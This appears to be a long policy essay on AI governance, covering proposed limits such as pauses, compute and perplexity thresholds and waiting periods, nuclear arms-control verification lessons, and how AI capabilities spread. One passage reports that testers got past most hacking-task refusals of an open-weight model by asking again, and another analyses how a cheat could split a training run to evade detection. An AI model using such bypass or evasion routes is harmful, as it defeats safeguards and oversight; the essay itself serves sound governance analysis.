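Four questions help to show whether a demand is as clear as the freeze:

1. Can a supporter say it in one sentence?
2. Does it name an act that somebody can measure?
3. Does it bind rivals equally?
4. Would people who knew the facts agree that a breach had happened?

The last question is about definitions. Whether inspectors could discover the facts is a separate problem.

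A freeze that applies the same terms to every country can still favor those that are ahead. The Arms Control Association (2025) published a new call for a "mutual and verifiable halt", this time addressed to every nuclear-armed state. The demand is as clear as Forsberg's, but a halt would leave countries with a few hundred warheads permanently behind the United States and Russia, which have thousands. China could similarly object to an AI freeze that began while American companies were ahead.

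### Pausing AI

"Pause AI" is even shorter than "freeze the arms race", but much less clear about what would have to stop. The "development" that PauseAI's treaty would halt could mean training new models, improving old ones, looking for better training methods or building data centres.

An AI pause would also face the freeze's problem with repairs. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter to close a gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and most supporters of a pause would presumably want to allow that. If a company's next safety update also made its model better at programming, it would be harder to say whether the company had repaired the model or built a new one. Data centres are like the aircraft that could carry either kind of bomb, because the same chips can run an existing model or train its successor.

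The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was more exact. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That phrase was the weak point, because people can measure a model's power in several ways that give different results.

Transformer doubts that protesters can draw a large crowd with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. The freeze was just as conditional, but Forsberg expressed the whole condition in the word "mutual". "A mutual pause" would state the condition for AI just as briefly, and campaigners could use a leaflet to explain who moves first.

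### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until both scientists and the public supported lifting it. More than 800 prominent people signed the statement, including Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, who explains his reasons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

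This demand is short and treats countries more or less equally. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so nobody would have to give it up, whereas the United States would have had to give up its bombs in 1946. Browne argues that every government could in principle agree to the ban, since none gains from a system that no one can control. A government that expects to control superintelligence would disagree.

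A breach is hard to define. ControlAI, which campaigns for the same kind of ban, defines superintelligent AI as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A model could outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and still not meet that definition, because it could have less power than a country such as France.

If a country had broken the nuclear freeze by deploying one extra missile, its rival would have had time to respond, but if a company built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the breach would be obvious only when it was too late to respond. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to forbid a step that comes before superintelligence is built.

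The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, tries to make a demand as clear as the nuclear freeze. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of its listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

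This is a serious objection to any list of early warning signs, because today's models already show some of them. Suppose a law listed "can write software for training AI" as a precursor. Many people who support banning superintelligence would be surprised to find that the ban covered their programming assistant. The drafters could require a higher level of ability, but then they would have to choose the level and a test for it, and the law would no longer be easy to explain.

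In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This demand names something that companies do, but it is hard to decide how much help from AI should count. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that models now help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A ban on any help would stop work that is routine today. If the ban covered only AI that runs a whole programme, a company could get around it by keeping one human nominally in charge.

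### Counting computation

A compute threshold replaces "too powerful" with a number. A developer can estimate the number before training begins:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

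Take a model with a trillion parameters, so N = 10¹², and 20 trillion training tokens, so D = 2 × 10¹³:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 12 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only those parameters.

"Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" is the closest AI equivalent to a limit on missiles. It prohibits a specific act, sets the same limit for everyone, and makes a breach something that can be calculated. But a developer could get around it with a small change. For example, training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit, and the result would probably be almost as good. The freeze had less of this problem because it called for no new missiles of any size.

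The count also leaves out the computation used to run the model. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, or 2 × 10¹² for this model. A direct answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the model first reasoned through the problem and produced 30,000 tokens in all, the answer would take 6 × 10¹⁶ operations and might be far better. The training compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in both cases.

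Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China wrongly assumed capabilities would come mainly from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies were already turning from larger runs to longer reasoning. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time.

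### Limiting perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed to measure what a model has learned rather than how much computation went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the formula is:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on perplexity is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

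Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

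Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

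OpenAI has so far proposed a measure but no specific limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on their essay, dismissed it as a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the demand, which forbids nothing until someone specifies a number, but it undervalues the measure, which OpenAI published even though it helps competitors see how far the company has got.

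Even experts would find it difficult to choose the number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against superintelligence, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

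The most important problem is that loss measures only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

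Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

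The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic trains models this way in thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the scores of GPT-4o and o1 support Kaplan's main point.

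A limit would also have to mean the same thing at every company. Each company now measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with a score of 0.76 at Anthropic. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model uses half as many tokens for the same text and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token will be twice as high. These problems look solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test, and Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models on the same texts in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, correcting for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

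Ivanov used the results to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Under a fixed limit, progress would therefore continue at about 52 per cent of the rate without one, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, which might put much more effort into reinforcement learning if pretraining were restricted.

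Larsen and colleagues would still support a perplexity limit with a reasonable third party in charge. They expect it to slow development somewhat and to give the industry a first standard it could improve. They would like it much more if it also restricted the search for better training methods, because otherwise companies could save up discoveries during the limit and use them all at once when it ended.

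### Waiting between models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined legislation under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait would not set a maximum.

A waiting period is easy to understand and measure, and it treats competitors fairly evenly, since the leader and the follower would lose the same amount of time. But the law would have to define "much stronger", which brings back the arguments about compute and perplexity. It would also have to define "help", because an engineer who asks the new model to find a bug in the training software has arguably broken the rule.

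The 90-day wait is also a small demand. If new generations came every 12 months and the wait delayed each one by the full 90 days, they would come about every 15 months instead. The wait might give evaluators enough time to find a serious problem, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the problem will take years to solve.

### A clear demand or an accurate one

The table compares the freeze with the AI demands.

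| Demand | One sentence? | Measurable act? | Equal for rivals? | Recognisable breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the arsenals were equal | Mostly |
| AI pause | Yes | Only with a definition | Yes, under a treaty | Only with a definition |
| Superintelligence ban | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps too late |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | No | Depends on the trait | Only within US jurisdiction | Often disputed |
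| Compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, under a treaty | Yes |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Perplexity limit | No | Yes | Only with a shared test | Only with auditors |

The compute threshold does best on the four tests, although it misses much of what makes a model capable. The tests measure clarity, so a campaign also has to check whether its demand covers the danger.

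OpenAI's own figures show that a clear demand could badly miss its target. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from other kinds of training. If campaigners had won a perplexity limit just below GPT-4o's score in 2024, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, and the campaigners might well have declared victory and stopped.

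The Partial Test Ban Treaty left a similar gap by allowing underground tests, but it was still worth having because those tests put far less fallout into the air. A partial AI limit could do harm if Kaplan is right that it would move companies towards a more dangerous kind of training. Before campaigners accept a partial limit, they should ask what companies would do instead and whether that would be safer.

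An accurate demand can also fail because it is too complicated for the public to follow. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures describe the danger better than any single number, but few voters could tell whether a company had complied. Officials and executives could weaken such a rule in private, and the public would have no reason to object. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to how much AI development AI itself does and whether monitoring is improving. Both are worth measuring, but neither would move many people to protest.

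A campaign can combine a simple sentence with a published definition. The sentence might be: "The United States and China should both stop training AI more capable than today's until independent scientists show that people can control it." The definition would fix a date for "today's" and set limits on several measures, including training compute, perplexity on a shared text and tests of the finished model. Passing the limit on any one would be a breach, so a company that put more effort into reinforcement learning would still be limited by the tests of the finished model. However, the rule would sometimes stop a model like GPT-4.5, which was large but less capable than o3.

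Publishing the definition early will lose some supporters, as the freeze campaign found when it asked Congress to cut off funding. Losing them before the vote is better than discovering afterwards that they had supported something else. Independent experts also need to be able to update the measures in the definition, because no campaign can foresee the next training method.

Campaigners should also decide in advance which changes to their demand they would reject. Jackson and Warner kept the word "freeze" but postponed the freeze until the United States had caught up. An AI bill that promised a pause "once American leadership is secure" would postpone the pause in the same way.

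## Showing that compliance could be checked

A government that agrees to limit AI will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to the agreement. Campaigners who can't explain how it could check will lose the argument to anyone who says the other side would cheat. Nuclear negotiators spent decades working out how to check each other's weapons. Some of their methods would work for the chips and buildings used to train AI, but they would work much less well for the models themselves.

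### How governments checked nuclear limits

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles, which they checked by satellite. The Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Missile silos stay in one place and are easy to photograph, so each side could count the other's from space.

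Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The START treaty of 1991 therefore used counting rules, which assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, in force from 2011, inspectors counted the actual warheads. The host country opened the nose of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

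New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. The two governments regularly exchanged data on these weapons, and before the pandemic they carried out 18 inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Exchanging data made lying harder, because a country that lied about its total had to invent figures for each base, and an inspection of one base could expose the false ones.

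In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and the exchanges stopped. American intelligence agencies kept monitoring Russia's arsenal from a distance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a State Department report that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but neither country now has a legal duty to do so or a right to inspect the other.

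The IAEA looks for diverted nuclear material rather than finished weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors weigh, seal and film it. This worked well at declared sites but repeatedly missed secret ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to those they had been visiting. Many governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to look beyond declared sites. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

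### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear limits could be hard to check, even though missiles are large objects. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that the Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Nuclear tests caused an even longer dispute.

In the early 1960s seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance with a test ban would require inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", and renewed it after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that the United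 States had already lowered its request from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten, and that he had hoped for a similar move in return. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union was still offering two or three.

Seismology could not settle whether seven inspections were enough and three too few. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how much spying it would accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The United States argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* observed in March 1963 that better seismology had made the American position look unwarranted.

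On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The two sides then settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which covered only tests they could detect without inspectors. AI negotiators may likewise be tempted to limit large training runs, which are fairly visible, and ignore better training methods, which are harder to detect.

### What inspectors could count in AI

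*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many proposals concentrate on computing power. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and large numbers of them use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, find the data centres, read the power meters and add up the computation.

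Inspectors could not count capability and would have to test it. If a government promised to destroy a model's weights, inspectors could watch it delete one copy without knowing whether another existed. Algorithms are even harder to check, because an engineer can remember a better training method, and that method may let a permitted training run produce a model that used to require a forbidden run.

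The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) concludes from problems like these that applying arms control's "count-and-cap" methods to AI is a category error. Like Horowitz and Kahn, it sees AI as a general-purpose technology, and it thinks countries are really competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count chips and energy, though it is harder to know whether they would still learn much about the danger from the count.

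*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The table lists seven of them, with the paper's readiness ratings.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Ready now | Misses companies that own their chips |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Ready now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from a climate simulation |
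| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Ready now | Slow and never continuous |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term | Smuggling |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Owners may try to relay signals |
| Hardware attestation | Whether a chip ran the declared work | Needs research for treaty use | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| On-chip FLOP counter | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

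A chip registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, move and disposal, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation but have no similar way to detect a chip. A location check could help, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 300 kilometres from the server.

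Usage logs would show what the chips had been doing. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and software has identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy. But the users in that test weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who are.

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a statement about the program it is running. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the program. Nvidia's H100 chips can do some of this, but Ansari reports that the feature did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. In another method, developers would save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors would rerun a few short stretches to see whether they got the same results.

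A government could open and alter its own chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be very expensive. Ansari therefore thinks it would be enough if tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

Apart from inspections, the tools that would be most useful for a treaty are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

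This timetable is a problem for PauseAI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which has a co-author from PauseAI, describes a "pause button" that includes chips that stop after a set amount of computation and licences that expire. The paper admits that these aren't ready, but also cites a forecast that AI could become critically dangerous as early as 2027 or 2028. A pause that soon would have to rely on inspectors, usage records and power meters.

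### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. "Useful" leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip would do:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A forbidden run would therefore need:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A site using that much power would be hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. But a cheat could spread the work over several sites or take longer.

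| Length of run | Sites | Chips in all | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 90 days | 10 | 32,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 360 days | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 360 days | 10 | 8,000 | 800 | 1.1 MW |

The sites in the last row would look like many ordinary data centres. But splitting the work doesn't reduce the total number of chips, so a registry could still reveal that one owner had too many. Cloud companies could also find a split run by comparing their records, but the law would need to require them to do so. Distant sites have to exchange data over slower connections, so a real run would probably take more chips than the table shows. Ansari reports that developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these is a hundredth the size of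 the trillion-parameter example in the previous section, but the methods are improving.

A longer run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret run in any month. A three-month run would have a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of going undetected, and a twelve-month run a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²). A cheat would still do better with the longer run if its smaller size cut the monthly chance of discovery to below about 2.6 per cent.

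The registry would also have to be nearly complete. If the world had 10 million such chips, the 32,000 needed for one forbidden run would be about 0.3% of them. A registry that omitted 1% of the chips could leave out enough for three forbidden runs.

Checking would get harder over time. As training methods improved, negotiators would have to lower the limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would mean looking for 3,200 chips instead of 32,000, and faster chips would reduce that number further.

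Inspectors must also find a training run before it ends, because finding it is of little use once the developer has copied the finished weights. The IAEA visits some nuclear sites every three months, and a 90-day run could fit between two visits. An AI agreement would therefore need frequent records as well as visits.

Undeclared data centres are the hardest thing to rule out. A country can show inspectors the data centres it has, but it can't easily show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

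### What else inspectors would learn

Inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that country. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight (Uppsala University, 2026), and the tradeoff may help explain why.

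Coe and Vaynman model a country that could arm in secret while a rival watches from outside. Slightly simplified, their condition for the country to keep a deal without inspections is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the benefit created by the deal, which the country would lose if it cheated and the rival found out. G is what the country would gain if it succeeded in arming, and k is the cost of trying. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

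Suppose, with invented numbers, that S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2. The right side is then 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, and the left side reaches 5 when τ is 0.375. Satellites and spies therefore need at least a 37.5 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If their chance is lower, the rival will want inspectors.

If G is 60, the right side is 11 and the left side can't exceed 10 even when detection is certain, so no verification system would make the deal hold. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may be in this position. Better monitoring could help only if that government came to believe it couldn't control a superintelligence it built, which would make G much smaller.

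Coe and Vaynman add a second condition for a deal with inspections. What the inspectors learn must not help the rival so much that it would rather break the deal and use the information. Inspections in Iraq in the 1990s did not meet this condition. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But he lived there, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and earlier inspection teams had included CIA agents. Saddam obstructed the searches, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

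The great powers faced a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in plain sight. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. AI data centres resemble aircraft factories, because the same chips can serve a hospital, a chatbot company or an army.

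The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The two sides settled on narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones.

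Coe and Vaynman expect that a trusted third party or better remote sensing would also help. They argue that talks on a freeze failed in 1964 but similar limits succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. Their evidence comes from only three periods, but the arms races in those periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

### A warning and a more hopeful view

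In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this history to a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, warns that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets, that better monitoring can also mean better spying, and that politicians have to decide how much verification is enough, because that question has no scientific answer.

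These problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which will make the other country less sure that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement will then demand more intrusive inspections, which will make the first country more afraid of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because a rival could use it to work out a company's plans by combining innocent-looking records of chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data. The rival could also store the records until it had a better AI system to analyse them.

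Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that they show whether a country is complying and let that country see what other information it has given away. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. Baker studied agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit arsenals and ban tests, and found that for each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system had no known major failure. For example, a network designed for about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Governments also accepted very intrusive rules. Nearly all of them told the IAEA where their nuclear power facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles.

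Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training need be no harder than the nuclear verification governments have already managed, provided they find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and start with a limited system that they can expand later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI. The research's main weakness is that few countries are known to have tried to cheat the strongest nuclear verification systems, so those systems' good record comes from few tests.

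Baker's optimism depends on solving the problem that Daley finds hardest. The INF sensor suggests that it can be solved when the question is narrow enough, such as whether certain chips did more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run. Finding out how capable a model is would be a broader task, and it would require giving outsiders access to a company's most valuable product. The combined demand in the previous section, which adds tests of the finished model to a compute threshold, would therefore cover more of the danger but be harder for a rival government to accept.

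### What to ask for first

Campaigners can demand reporting before they demand limits. Companies would tell their own governments about large training runs, and governments would then exchange summaries. President Biden's executive order required these reports while it was in force. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a scheme, although nobody had tested whether the reports were accurate. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

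A good reporting law would let regulators add inspections without new legislation. When the IAEA needed to improve its system, changes that its members could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those that each country had to ratify. The danger is that officials will treat reporting as a substitute for limits. Campaigners who think there is little time can ask for a law that starts reporting at once and sets a date for limits to begin.

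Advocates should also make funding for verification research an early demand. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas for checking a complete nuclear test ban before governments agreed on a treaty, and there may not be that much time to prepare for an AI pause. Ansari advises governments to pay for the research rather than pass laws that assume the tools exist. People who oppose a pause could support this funding, since the same tools would help catch chip smugglers. Daley suggests that agencies, companies and independent scientists start with unofficial trials to see what each method can detect, how quickly it works and which secrets it leaks.

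Any verification system will leave some uncertainty, and opponents will use it. During the test-ban debate, critics pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. They were right, but digging the cavity and keeping it secret would have been difficult. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

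A campaign can propose a standard before the debate begins, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret 10²⁶ FLOP training run within 30 days. Critics would then have to show that a method of evasion could push the chance of detection below that standard, and supporters would have to admit it when one did. The IAEA already aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites.

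Campaigners still have a harder question to answer than the nuclear movement did. A few extra Russian warheads in 2024 made little difference to deterrence, but someone who says a single AI model could kill everyone can expect to be asked why a 10 per cent chance of failing to detect its training run is acceptable. The best reply is that without an agreement, nobody would need to hide the run.

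## Planning for capabilities that spread quickly

Campaigners for a nuclear test ban could wait through slow negotiations because nuclear weapons spread slowly. Three countries had them when talks on a ban began in 1958, and only France had joined them by the time the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. How long AI campaigners can wait depends on how fast AI capabilities spread. If a treaty took five years to negotiate, many more companies and countries might by then be able to do what only a few can do today.

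### Why the bomb spread slowly

More than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The knowledge spread much faster than the weapons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, but a study that Hatz reviewed found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, and one of them, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, described the American plutonium bomb to the Soviets in 1945. The Soviet Union still could not test a copy until August 1949, largely because it first had to find enough uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium.

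The need for fissile material limited how quickly nuclear weapons spread, and better designs have not made it much less necessary. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough. Making the material became easier. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the buyers still needed large plants, and Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice.

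### How an AI capability spreads

The quickest way to spread an AI capability is to copy the model's weights. When a developer publishes them, other people get the whole capability without training anything. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the model don't help much. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past most of the refusals by asking again.

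Competitors can also rebuild a capability from published papers, gossip or the knowledge of people they hire. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. Several other companies had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Knowing that something is possible gives researchers a good reason to work on it.

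A third route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude.

A distilled model is usually less capable than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. Models distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several times over. This is a big help to a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute, but it probably doesn't close the whole gap,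 and the company would still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The table also includes AISI's results, two later findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and results from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks.

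| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Broad index of abilities (May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI (mid-2026) | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September 2026) | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

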